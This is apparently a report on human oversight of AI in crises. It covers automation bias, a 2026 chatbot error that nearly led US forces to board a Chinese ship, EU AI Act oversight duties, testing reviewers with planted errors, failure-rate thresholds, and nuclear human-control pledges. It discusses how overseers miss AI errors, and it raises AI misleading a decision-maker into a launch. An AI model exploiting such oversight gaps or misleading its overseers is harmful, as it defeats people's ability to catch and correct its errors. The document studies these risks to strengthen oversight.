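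Operators get less practice at taking over as automation becomes more reliable. If an autopilot unexpectedly hands back control once in 1,000 flight hours, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would face this about once every 15 months. If the autopilot were ten times as reliable, the interval would be about 12.5 years. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training. Flight 447 partly fits her account, because the crew suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. However, Stein warns against reducing the accident to automation bias.

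Reviewers can also miss AI errors when they have plenty of time. Stein, of the Breakthrough Institute, an American research organisation, discusses regulators who use AI to help review the safety of nuclear plants. They have months rather than seconds, and several people read each file. But if an AI tool is right 95 per cent of the time, 19 out of 20 checks find nothing wrong, and reviewers may come to see checking as a waste of effort. Each may also assume that another has checked. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing irregularities that automation had failed to flag.

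He admits that there is little direct evidence from nuclear regulators, because few use such tools yet. He proposes, among other measures, regular exercises in which staff do the review by hand. Aviation research suggests that practice with deliberate failures reduces automation bias more than warnings that failures are possible, but does not eliminate it.

### Petrov, the Patriot crews and the Chinese ship

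Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 is the best-known success of human oversight. Keating suggests that people have someone like him in mind when they insist, as the United States and China did in 2024, that humans must control nuclear weapons. Petrov used his own knowledge to question the computer's alarm, doubting that a real attack would be so small and that such a new system was reliable. In a 2013 BBC interview, he added that radar operators had told him they saw no missiles, although he was instructed to rely on the computer. He had the authority to judge the alarm false, and he reported a malfunction.

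But Petrov also told the BBC that he had never been certain, and put the odds at 50:50. He was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he believed that a colleague in his place would have raised the alarm. If he was right, Soviet oversight worked that night because of who was on duty. Oversight would have been more dependable if every duty officer had been under instructions to compare the computer's warning with the radar.

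American crews of the Patriot air-defence system had much less information during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In two incidents they shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Stein cites an analysis that put much of the blame on the crews' unwarranted trust in the system's target classifications, which their training had encouraged.

According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry into the Tornado, the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, apparently heading straight for the Patriot's crew. The crew sent an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms, and they lacked the communications equipment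 that would have given them a wider picture of the airspace.

The crew could have refused to fire, and the inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited. But they believed a missile was about to hit them, so waiting seemed unsafe. The missing reply also seemed to confirm the system's classification. It was separate evidence, but weak, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder does not reply either.

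*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes the most recent case. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. According to *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, Ynetnews' summary of the CNN story, an analyst at Special Operations Command had put information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. American personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the report and stopped the operation.

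CNN based its account on four unnamed sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. Other outlets' accounts, such as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), repeat CNN's reporting without confirming it. One source's remark that the report "almost started a war" is an opinion about what China would have done.

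If the account is accurate, people caught the error, but very late. The commanders had more time than Petrov or the Patriot crew, and they could safely have kept watching the ship while someone checked the cargo. But they had no sign that anything needed checking. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the report was formatted like any other and commanders treated it as accurate. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to question their data. In her view, AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

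More readers would not necessarily have caught the error. If they all read only the finished report, and nothing in it looks wrong, they may all miss it. Someone has to go back to the cargo data. According to Ynetnews, officials say the American military has no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before commanders act on it. Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias, which is plausible, but nobody outside the military knows what the analyst checked or why officials decided to look again.

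### When advice becomes the decision

On the Chinese ship, someone could still check the cargo without the chatbot. Danielsson and Uthemann worry that finance could reach a stage where nobody can check the AI's conclusions independently. They imagine an authority that uses AI for routine supervision, where it performs well and earns trust. The authority then starts using it to search the whole financial system for weaknesses and to compare ways of resolving a crisis. The AI's model of the system may not be intelligible to the people who run it. If it presents one option that looks sensible and another that looks disastrous, they have little real choice, even though the decision is formally theirs.

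By then, turning the system off may look too dangerous, because the authority needs it for other vital work. Danielsson and Uthemann contrast this with today's stock exchanges, which can halt trading during a sudden crash. In his slides *AI and financial stability* (2025), Danielsson compares the process to the Peter principle, the idea that organisations promote people who do well until they reach a job they cannot do. AI that does well at fraud detection, where there is plenty of data, could similarly be given crisis management, where there is very little. He therefore doubts officials who promise never to use AI for a particular purpose.

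On this argument, three of the five conditions could disappear even if the official's formal powers stayed the same. The official would have no independent information, no staff able to do the analysis by hand, and no safe alternative to the AI's advice. In 2024, however, Danielsson and Uthemann believed, on anecdotal evidence, that most financial authorities still used AI only for routine forecasting and basic analysis. They also note that human advisers present ministers with one sensible option and one disastrous one, so part of the problem predates AI.

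Danielsson and Uthemann recommend that authorities consult AI systems from several vendors and avoid using the same ones as the banks they supervise. This would help to the extent that the systems make different mistakes. It would not restore the staff's own skills, so an authority would also need people who regularly do the work without AI.

Military advice can gain the same kind of influence. *Technology and tactics* (Assaad and Williams, 2026) describes an imaginary system that compares sensor data and intelligence with peacetime patterns and gives a leader a threat analysis. The analysis also feeds models that suggest responses. The leader has human advisers and need not use the system. But if the analysis is wrong, the suggested responses will still be consistent with it, and the leader might mistake that consistency for confirmation.

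### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes several of these conditions legal requirements. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. They should also remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

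These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as controlling the electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts.

The Act would do little for most of the crisis decisions discussed here, because it excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes and its list of high-risk uses does not mention advice on bank rescues. Even where Article 14 applies, it does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. An organisation could give a well-trained reviewer a stop button without knowing whether the reviewer catches 90 per cent of errors or 30. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard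 on its own, since Stein cites a review that found the bias even among people who had been told the system was imperfect.

The article's most specific rule concerns systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second check adds less protection if both people look at the same poor photograph.

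### Testing the overseers

An organisation can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by inserting known errors into the material they review. Airports do this routinely, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices.

Testing the AI and the reviewer separately can also save a lot of effort. Suppose an AI system gets through 3,000 representative trials without an error, which puts its error rate below 1 in 1,000. Reviewers then catch all of 60 inserted errors, which puts their miss rate below 5 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a combined failure rate below 1 in 20,000. Each bound holds with 95 per cent confidence, so both hold with at least 90 per cent confidence. Testing the pair together would take about 60,000 trials to support the same claim, and a person would have to review each one.

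Testing reviewers with inserted errors works only if those errors resemble the ones the AI really makes. Testers might have measured a catch rate of about 92 per cent among the physicians in Chanda's study if they had used only wrong answers with irrelevant citations, but 35 per cent if the citations had seemed to support the wrong answers.

Inserted errors also have to be rare, because people are more likely to miss things they seldom see. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 in 100 did. A test in which a third of the AI's answers are wrong may therefore make reviewers look more alert than they would be at work. But if only 1 case in 100 contains an inserted error, a reviewer would need to handle 6,000 cases to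 see 60 errors. Airport screeners check that many bags fairly quickly, but an official who reviews warnings of financial crises will never see that many cases.

A good result from routine work may also fail to carry over to a crisis for other reasons. The reviewer may have five minutes instead of an hour, and may be frightened. Superiors may already have committed themselves, as when the aircraft were on their way to the Chinese ship. The AI will probably make more errors too, because a crisis differs from its training data. Suppose its error rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, while the share of errors the reviewer catches falls from 90 to 30 per cent. The rate of uncaught errors would then rise from 1 in 10,000 to 7 in 100.

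Exercises can reproduce some of the conditions in which people have to catch errors. A military command could plant a false cargo identification in a practice report, set a deadline, and see whether anyone checks the original data before the simulated boarding. Because the testers know what the ship is carrying, they could repeat the exercise many times with different staff. They cannot plant a known error in a judgement about whether an opponent is bluffing or whether a bank's failure will spread, because nobody knows the right answer.

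## Failure-rate thresholds and outright bans

After measuring how often an AI system and its overseers fail, an organisation still has to decide whether that rate is low enough. An *acceptance threshold* states the level of risk or performance that a system must meet before anyone may use it. A *fixed rate* sets a maximum frequency of dangerous failure. A *comparative rule* requires the system to do at least as well as a person, or as the system it would replace. A *ban* rules out a use however well the system performs.

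To apply a fixed failure-rate threshold, testers need to measure the system's failure rate. To apply a comparative rule, they also need the failure rate of whatever the system would replace. A ban requires neither measurement, but someone still has to be able to tell whether a particular use falls under it.

### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours came from accident records and a guess. The official guidance to the European certification rule CS-25.1309 sets out the reasoning.

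1. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes.
2. About a tenth of these accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems, which is one per 10 million hours. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse.
3. To divide this total among the systems, they assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could be catastrophic. The guidance admits that this number is arbitrary. An equal share for each is one per billion hours.

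The limit therefore applies to each type of catastrophic failure, not to the whole aircraft. Suppose 1,000 airliners of one model each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, or 75 million hours in total. A type of failure that occurs as often as the limit allows has about a 7 per cent chance of ever happening in that fleet. If all 100 types occurred that often, the fleet would have seven or eight catastrophes on average.

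Manufacturers mostly use calculation to show that they meet the limit. If each of two independent pumps fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The pumps' failure rates come from tests and years of service. Software has no comparable rate, so regulators rely on the development process in DO-178C instead. An AI developer who adopts aviation's limit therefore can't use the usual evidence to show that a system meets it.

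### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the industrial standard mentioned earlier, grades safety functions into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). For a function that is needed at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, the standard limits the probability of a dangerous failure each time it is needed. For a function that acts more often or continuously, it limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

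| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Engineers choose a safety integrity level (SIL) based on how much they need to reduce a risk. Suppose a chemical vessel would burst once in 10 years without protection, and the operator can tolerate less than one burst in 10,000 years. The shutdown system must then fail less than once in 1,000 demands, which is SIL 3.

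SIL 4 begins at 1 failure in 10,000 demands, which is about where Rushby put the limit of feasible testing. The standard's failure-rate limits apply mainly to random hardware faults. For software, it prescribes stricter development methods at each higher level. Its 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

### Limits on the risk to people

The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, bases its limits on harm to people. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public on whom someone else imposes the risk. It regards a risk below about 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable.

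When the risk falls between the two levels, the operator must keep reducing it until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. A cheap safeguard can therefore be compulsory even for a system well within the upper limit.

To apply these figures to a machine, engineers need to know how likely each failure is to kill someone. If each failure of a factory controller had a 1 in 100 chance of killing a particular neighbour, one failure every 100 years would put that neighbour's risk at the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. The risk would be broadly acceptable only if the controller failed no more than once every 10,000 years.

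The HSE has a separate limit for large accidents. It considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it is expected to happen more often than once every 5,000 years. This limit matters because a plant can pose very little risk to each neighbour and still be capable of killing all of them in one accident.

### Comparative rules for driverless cars

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German government said that authorities should license automated driving only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving. Engineers now usually call this a *positive risk balance*. The rule allows a driverless car to cause crashes that a person would have avoided if it prevents more harm than it adds.

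The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is more demanding. It requires ministers to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a standard that excludes the drunk and distracted drivers who make the average worse. The principles must also aim to make roads in Great Britain safer with the vehicles than without them, which resembles a positive risk balance. The Act doesn't set a failure rate for either aim.

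The difference can decide whether a car passes. Suppose dangerous drivers cover 5 per cent of all miles but cause 30 per cent of crashes. Everyone else then crashes about 74 per cent as often as the average driver. A car that crashes 80 per cent as often as the average driver would improve road safety but still be worse than a careful driver. Waymo's 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes would pass either rule in this example by a wide margin, but a developer with a smaller advantage would need a good estimate of how careful drivers perform, and police records don't separate them from the rest.

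Comparative rules can also require more testing than they seem to. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles assumes no deaths during testing. If the cars' death rate is 20 per cent lower than that of human drivers, it takes about 11 billion miles of driving to have a good chance of proving it.

### When a better average hides a new disaster

A system can reduce harm on average and still introduce a new type of disaster. Suppose a country has 1,600 road deaths a year, and automated cars replace all its drivers. Ordinary crashes then kill 800 people a year. But all the cars use the same software, and about once in 50 years a faulty update makes thousands of them crash on the same day, killing 20,000 people. That adds an average of 400 deaths a year, for a total of 1,200.

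The cars pass a test of positive risk balance, because 1,200 is less than 1,600. They also have about an 82 per cent chance of avoiding the disaster for their first ten years. If they do, the statistics for those years would show that deaths had halved. Human drivers in this example make many more mistakes, but they do not all make the same mistake on the same day.

A regulator could deal with this by adding a separate limit on large accidents. The faulty update would happen 100 times as often as the HSE's limit allows for accidents that kill 50 or more people. No crash record could show that the cars met such a limit, so the evidence would have to come from their design. For example, the manufacturer could send each update to 1 per cent of the cars first and wait before sending it to the rest.

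The same problem would arise in finance if every regulator and bank relied on one AI adviser, even one that prevented most small bank failures.

### Levy and Perl's proposal

AI laws mostly don't state an acceptable failure rate. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) examined the EU AI Act, the main US and Chinese rules and the Council of Europe's AI convention, and found that no major framework says in measurable terms how much risk is acceptable. The AI Act's prominent number, 10^25 computing operations, measures how much computation went into training a model rather than its failure rate.

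Rules for particular industries can be more specific. A footnote to the EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. But manufacturers may use other measures, so even this is not a firm limit.

Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, propose that a public authority first set the acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs over which the system has to meet it. They compare this to setting a speed limit, because engineers can calculate how many crashes a limit would allow but not how many are acceptable. The developer would then run a statistical test on the system, such as an image-recognition network, to put an upper bound on its failure rate.

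1. Draw a sample of images that the network classifies correctly, such as photographs of pedestrians.
2. Make many copies of each image and disturb them at random, for example with glare or electronic noise, within the agreed range.
3. Run the copies through the network and record how confident it is in its best wrong answer each time.
4. Fit a normal curve to these scores and use it to estimate how often a wrong answer would win.
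5. Average the estimates over all the images and add a margin for sampling error. The network passes if the result is no higher than the authority's limit.

The tester does not need to see inside the network, and can repeat the test after every update. On the small ACAS Xu networks, the method's estimates differed from the exact probabilities by less than 1 per cent and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

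Levy and Perl illustrate the proposal with an emergency braking system that has to detect pedestrians. They adopt aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours and divide it among glare, a scratched lens and noise from an ageing sensor. A condition that occurs less often can have a higher failure rate while it lasts. For example, noise that is always present might be allowed 0.4 failures per billion hours. Glare present 5 per cent of the time could then be allowed 6 failures per billion hours of glare, and scratches present 1 per cent of the time could be allowed 30. Glare and scratches would each contribute 0.3 failures per billion hours overall, bringing the total to 1.

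This is an illustration of the procedure, and Levy and Perl report no measured failure rate for any braking system. It also has a serious practical difficulty. They propose to calculate the sample size in advance with Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. To keep the error within one in a billion at 99 per cent confidence, the number of images is

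ln(100) ÷ (2 × (1/1,000,000,000)²) ≈ 2.3 billion billion

Testing that many images at a million a second would take about 73,000 years. The 4.6/p rule for failure-free tests would need only 4.6 billion images. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative and might lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough. The case study also gives no conversion between a probability per image and a rate per hour, which are very different because a camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour.

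The method's reliance on a normal curve is another weak point. On a normal curve, a result six standard deviations above the average occurs about once in a billion trials. If the true spread is just 10 per cent wider than the tester's estimate, it occurs about 25 times as often. Agreement to within 1 per cent on the ACAS Xu networks is weak evidence of accuracy that far out. For language models with random typing errors, the scores often do not follow a normal curve, and Levy and Perl accept that the method's formal guarantee then fails.

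The most important limit is that randomly disturbing known images does not sample new situations. Adding glare to a photograph of a person crossing the road makes the same person harder to detect, but it will never produce someone lying in the road under a blanket if the original sample had no such image. The test also starts only from images that the network gets right, so testers would need another way to count the pedestrians it misses in the undisturbed images. Levy and Perl say that a certificate would not cover inputs outside the agreed range, and that a runtime monitor would have to detect such inputs.

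The argument for a public limit holds even if the statistical test is inadequate. At present, a developer can decide privately what counts as safe enough. If an authority had to publish a numerical limit, it would have to defend that number, and outsiders could judge whether the evidence came close to showing that a system met it.

### A fixed rate for nuclear warning

Suppose a government wants an AI system to decide whether sensor events are attacks, and will tolerate one mistaken action in 10,000 years. Suppose also that there are 1,000 events a year, a realistic order of magnitude given NORAD's 3,703 routine conferences in eighteen months. The system will judge 10 million events in 10,000 years, so its failure rate must be below 1 in 10 million per event. By the 3/p rule, testers need about 30 million events without a failure, which would take 30,000 years of operation.

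Replaying old recordings would be much faster, since 30 million replays at one a second would take less than a year. But 30 years of recordings would contain only 30,000 different events, and repeating them would not add independent trials. If the system handled every event correctly, the test would support an upper bound of one mistaken action per 10,000 events, or one every 10 years.

An independent check makes the target much easier to reach. If the check stops 99 per cent of the system's errors, the system itself can fail up to once in 100,000 events. Testers then need 300,000 clean events, or 300 years. They also have to show that the check stops 99 per cent of errors, which takes about 300 planted errors with none missed.

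The 300-year figure assumes that the check is independent. Suppose 5 per cent of the system's errors come from corrupted data that also misleads the check. About 6 per cent of all errors would then get through, and the time required would rise from 300 years to about 1,800. Testers could easily miss this if they planted only other kinds of errors.

This calculation covers only false alarms. The government would also need to set a limit on missed attacks, but there are no real cases for testing whether a system meets it.

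In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) want nuclear states to agree on a numerical limit on risk. Their example is a risk of accidental launch below 1 in 10 million a year for the whole chain of people and machines. They take the idea from the regulation of nuclear power. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release in a million years of reactor operation, and regulators have increasingly let operators choose how to meet such goals.

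Saltini and Pan would estimate the risk with an *event tree*, a diagram that follows an initial fault through each safeguard that might stop it. Suppose an AI system invents threat data once in 10 years. Other systems fail to correct the data 1 time in 100, and officers who check the original sensor data miss the error 1 time in 10. The chance that the false data reaches the people who recommend a strike is

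1/10 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/10,000 per year

If a launch always followed, this would be 1,000 times the proposed limit. The designers would have to remove the AI system or add a safeguard that fails no more than 1 time in 1,000. An event tree helps identify which safeguard matters most, but multiplying the branch probabilities this way assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Saltini and Pan also note that such methods deal poorly with human and organisational failures, which matter a great deal in a crisis.

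A limit of 1 in 10 million a year may not be strict enough. If a nuclear war killed 50 million people, reducing the HSE's limit for large accidents in proportion would give 1 in 5 billion a year, which is 500 times stricter. This is only a comparison, because the HSE did not design its limit for nuclear war. Saltini and Pan accept that states may find they cannot estimate the risk with confidence, or that the lowest achievable risk is still too high. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show that a promise of human control is not enough.

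### Promises of human control

On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have all made some commitment of this kind, and India and Pakistan have issued similar statements.

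| Date | Who acted | Position on AI and nuclear weapons | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | US Congress | AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out the president's decisions | Statement of policy in a defence law |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Humans must keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems | Non-binding resolution |
| May 2026 | US government | A human stays "in the loop" for informing and carrying out the president's decisions | National policy |
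| June 2026 | US Senate committee | No use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Draft law |
| December 2026 | 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons | Nuclear states should keep their weapons under human control | Appeal |

The nuclear states have been reluctant to go beyond their own statements. The UN General Assembly's resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), also urges them to publish policies that put human control into practice. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear states, including the United States, Russia and Britain, voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS. All nine boycotted the December 2026 conference, according to WSB's *UN conference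 urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

The Senate committee's text comes closest to an enforceable ban. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the text would still permit AI to help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit. As of mid-November 2026, Congress had not passed the defence bill containing the committee's text, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain.

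These measures differ in how much of the decision they cover. The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under its wording, AI could classify the warning, recommend a response and pick the targets, as long as a person gave the order. The United States, Britain and France had gone further in 2022, when they promised human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" the decision. "Informing" presumably includes early warning, but the Arms Control Association says states have not agreed on definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations.

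The narrower wording may exclude very little. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* describes Perimeter, a system that the Soviet Union reportedly built in the 1980s in case an attack destroyed its leadership. If Perimeter's sensors detected a nuclear attack and no signal came from senior commanders, it would pass launch authority to a relatively junior officer. A person would still make the final decision, so a government could claim that Perimeter complied with the narrower wording.

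### Should better performance ever lift a ban?

None of these promises contains an exception for an AI system that performs well enough. It makes sense to leave one out, because a performance threshold gives developers a target, and a government under pressure might accept a weak test as proof that a system had met it. Danielsson's worry about AI gradually moving from routine work into crisis management applies here too. A flat ban on AI ordering a launch also leaves less room for argument than a ban that ends once a system's error rate is below 1 in 10 million.

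A ban also requires less trust between rivals. A state would be unlikely to let a rival inspect its warning software or the results of secret tests, but the rival can at least understand a public promise. Saltini and Pan say, however, that there is no simple way to check whether a state is keeping such a promise.

The main argument against a permanent ban is that it could one day keep humans in charge when AI would judge better. Saltini and Pan raise a more immediate objection, that promises of human control create a false sense of security because an AI system can cause a launch by misleading the person who decides. A ban on AI launch decisions would not prevent that.

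Other critics think the promises change nothing. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that political leaders would never give up such an important decision, so Biden and Xi agreed not to do something they had never considered. That may well be true of the two presidents, but it is less convincing as a general rule, since the Soviet Union reportedly built a system to transfer the decision if its leaders were dead. ChinaTalk treats the agreement as only a starting point, and Scharre and Depp, writing in War on the Rocks in 2026, called it "a valuable first step".

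Whether a ban should be permanent depends on the reason for it. Someone who supports it because nobody can measure how AI performs in nuclear crises should be willing to reconsider if good evidence appears. Someone who thinks only an accountable human has the right to make such a decision should keep supporting the ban even if the AI is better. Both can support the same ban today because there is no realistic way to get the evidence that would make them disagree.

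Supporters of human control increasingly want more specific limits. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association, calls a human in the loop necessary but clearly insufficient. He proposes that states keep early-warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch authority and not use AI to select nuclear targets. These bans on particular designs and tasks still allow AI to be used to analyse satellite images, and they give governments more precise instructions than "maintain human control".

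### Zero tolerance for failures

Scharre has asked for a stricter standard than any of the fixed rates. He accepts that some errors may be tolerable when the worst result is a car crash, or even an airstrike on the wrong target. But according to Breaking Defense (2025), he said in the 2025 debate that AI is "nowhere near reliable enough for applications that require zero tolerance for failures", and he put nuclear command and control in that category.

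No test can confirm that a system, even a perfect one, meets a requirement of zero failures, because the 3/n upper bound on the failure rate never reaches zero. A billion trials without a failure would still leave a possible failure rate of 1 in 333 million.

People and conventional computers could not meet a zero-tolerance standard either. The false alarm of June 1980 began with a faulty chip, and the officers who caught the error might have missed it on another night. If the standard applied to every part of nuclear command, it would rule out both the system that AI would replace and improvements to that system. For example, software that checks whether each warning message matches its input can fail, but a warning system is probably safer with it than without it.

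Scharre's demand makes more sense as a reason for banning AI from certain decisions than as a standard for testing it. His point is that a nuclear war would be so destructive that the error rates people accept elsewhere are irrelevant. That is a strong reason to keep AI out of the launch decision, where nobody can show that its failures are rare enough, but a much weaker one for tasks like routing messages, where engineers can measure the errors and catch most of them.

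Engineers come closest to a zero failure rate when they remove the means of failure. If the warning software has no connection to the launch controls, as Kimball proposes, it cannot launch a missile by itself, whatever mistake it makes. An inspector with access to the equipment could check for a connection directly, without waiting 30,000 years. But a false warning from the software could still convince an officer that an attack was under way.

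## Published criteria applied to the same cases

A threshold limits how often a system may fail, but an organisation often has to decide earlier whether a task suits AI at all. Economists, engineers, defence officials and nuclear specialists have published criteria for that decision. The criteria mostly lead to the same answer in easy cases. They lead to different answers, or none, when a task has plenty of data but a terrible worst case, when the AI only advises, or when someone can check its output before use.

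### Six questions for financial authorities

Danielsson and Uthemann wrote their criteria for central banks and financial regulators. VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* summarizes them as six questions about data, fixed rules, clear objectives, who decides, who is responsible and how bad a mistake would be. In the full paper, they rate seven groups of tasks on each question, and three of those groups show the range of ratings.

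| Question | Fraud checks and compliance | Failure of a small bank | Global systemic crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there enough data? | Ample | Limited | Very rare or none |
| Do the rules stay fixed? | Almost entirely | Partly | No |
| Are the objectives clear? | Yes | Yes | Complex and conflicting |
| Who decides? | One authority | Mostly one authority | Several, in several countries |
| Is responsibility clear? | Mostly | Mostly | Not even afterwards |
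| How bad are mistakes? | Small | Moderate | Very severe |

Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI does better than people at compliance, standard supervision and risk management, but could misdirect policymakers in a systemic crisis. In an earlier version of the paper, they claimed that people keep the advantage over AI in times of extreme stress. In the 2024 version, they say only that resolving a crisis is as difficult for AI as for human regulators, "if not more so". The weaker claim is easier to defend, since nobody has measured how often AI or human regulators would fail.

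The question about who decides is less useful outside finance. A task that one official can do alone is easier to hand to a machine than a bank rescue that several governments negotiate. But the American president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Taken literally, the criterion would make this a point in favour of using AI for that decision, although sole authority also means that nobody else has to agree before a mistake takes effect.

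Danielsson and Uthemann don't say how to combine the answers to their six questions. The omission rarely matters in their examples, because most tasks do well on nearly all the questions or badly on nearly all of them.

### Cummings on uncertainty

In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021), the engineer Mary Cummings ranks tasks in four levels by the kind of reasoning they need and illustrates each level with driving.

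1. *Skill*: keeping a car between clear lane markings.
2. *Rules*: seeing a stop sign and carrying out the procedure for stopping.
3. *Knowledge*: working out that a sign half-covered by leaves is a stop sign.
4. *Expertise*: deciding what to do when several traffic signs contradict each other.

Uncertainty increases with each level. At the lower levels, a system can work mostly from sensor data. At the higher levels, it has to fill in missing information using expectations and an understanding of the situation, which Cummings calls top-down reasoning. She argues that machine learning fundamentally lacks this ability, and that AI should therefore not operate in safety-critical systems without significant human oversight. One of her examples is a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas that a slowly reversing lorry hit in 2017. The lorry driver expected the shuttle to back up, as a human driver would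 have, but the shuttle had no rule for that and could not drive in reverse.

Cummings also rated driverless cars on NASA's scale, which grades technologies from 1 to 9 by how ready they are for use. A prototype reaches level 6 once it has worked in a relevant environment and level 7 once it has worked in a realistic one. She put driverless cars at level 6 because they had given impressive demonstrations in Arizona and California but could not reliably handle rain, snow or low sun.

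Later evidence has weakened part of her argument. Waymo's cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and by September 2026 an AI system could work out unfamiliar games about as well as ordinary players. The point at which machines stop being good enough has therefore changed since 2021, but the ranking still seems useful as a guide to which tasks are hardest to test, because uncertain situations also vary the most.

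### Goldfarb and Lindsay on data and judgement

According to Georgia Tech's summary, the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay divide a decision into data about the situation, a prediction based on the data, a judgement about which action best serves one's goals, and the action itself. The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* gives the example of an umbrella. A machine can predict rain from past weather, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth the trouble of carrying one.

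*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) argues that machine learning has made prediction easier, which makes good data and clear judgement more valuable. Both may be missing in war. A military that relies more on AI would therefore depend more on people.

Their two conditions, good data and a clear goal, allow four combinations. If both hold, a machine can do the whole task. If the data are good but people disagree about the goal, the machine can predict and leave the choice to a person. If the goal is clear but the data are poor, the system may fail without warning, and people may still be tempted to automate the task because it looks simple. If neither holds, a machine can do little reliably.

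Lindsay later added that institutions help create these conditions. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that armed forces are more likely to use AI in orderly settings, and will need more administrative procedures to make it work. For a taxi, lane markings, traffic law and licensing make other drivers fairly predictable, whereas an enemy tries to be unpredictable.

### Rules for aircraft and weapons

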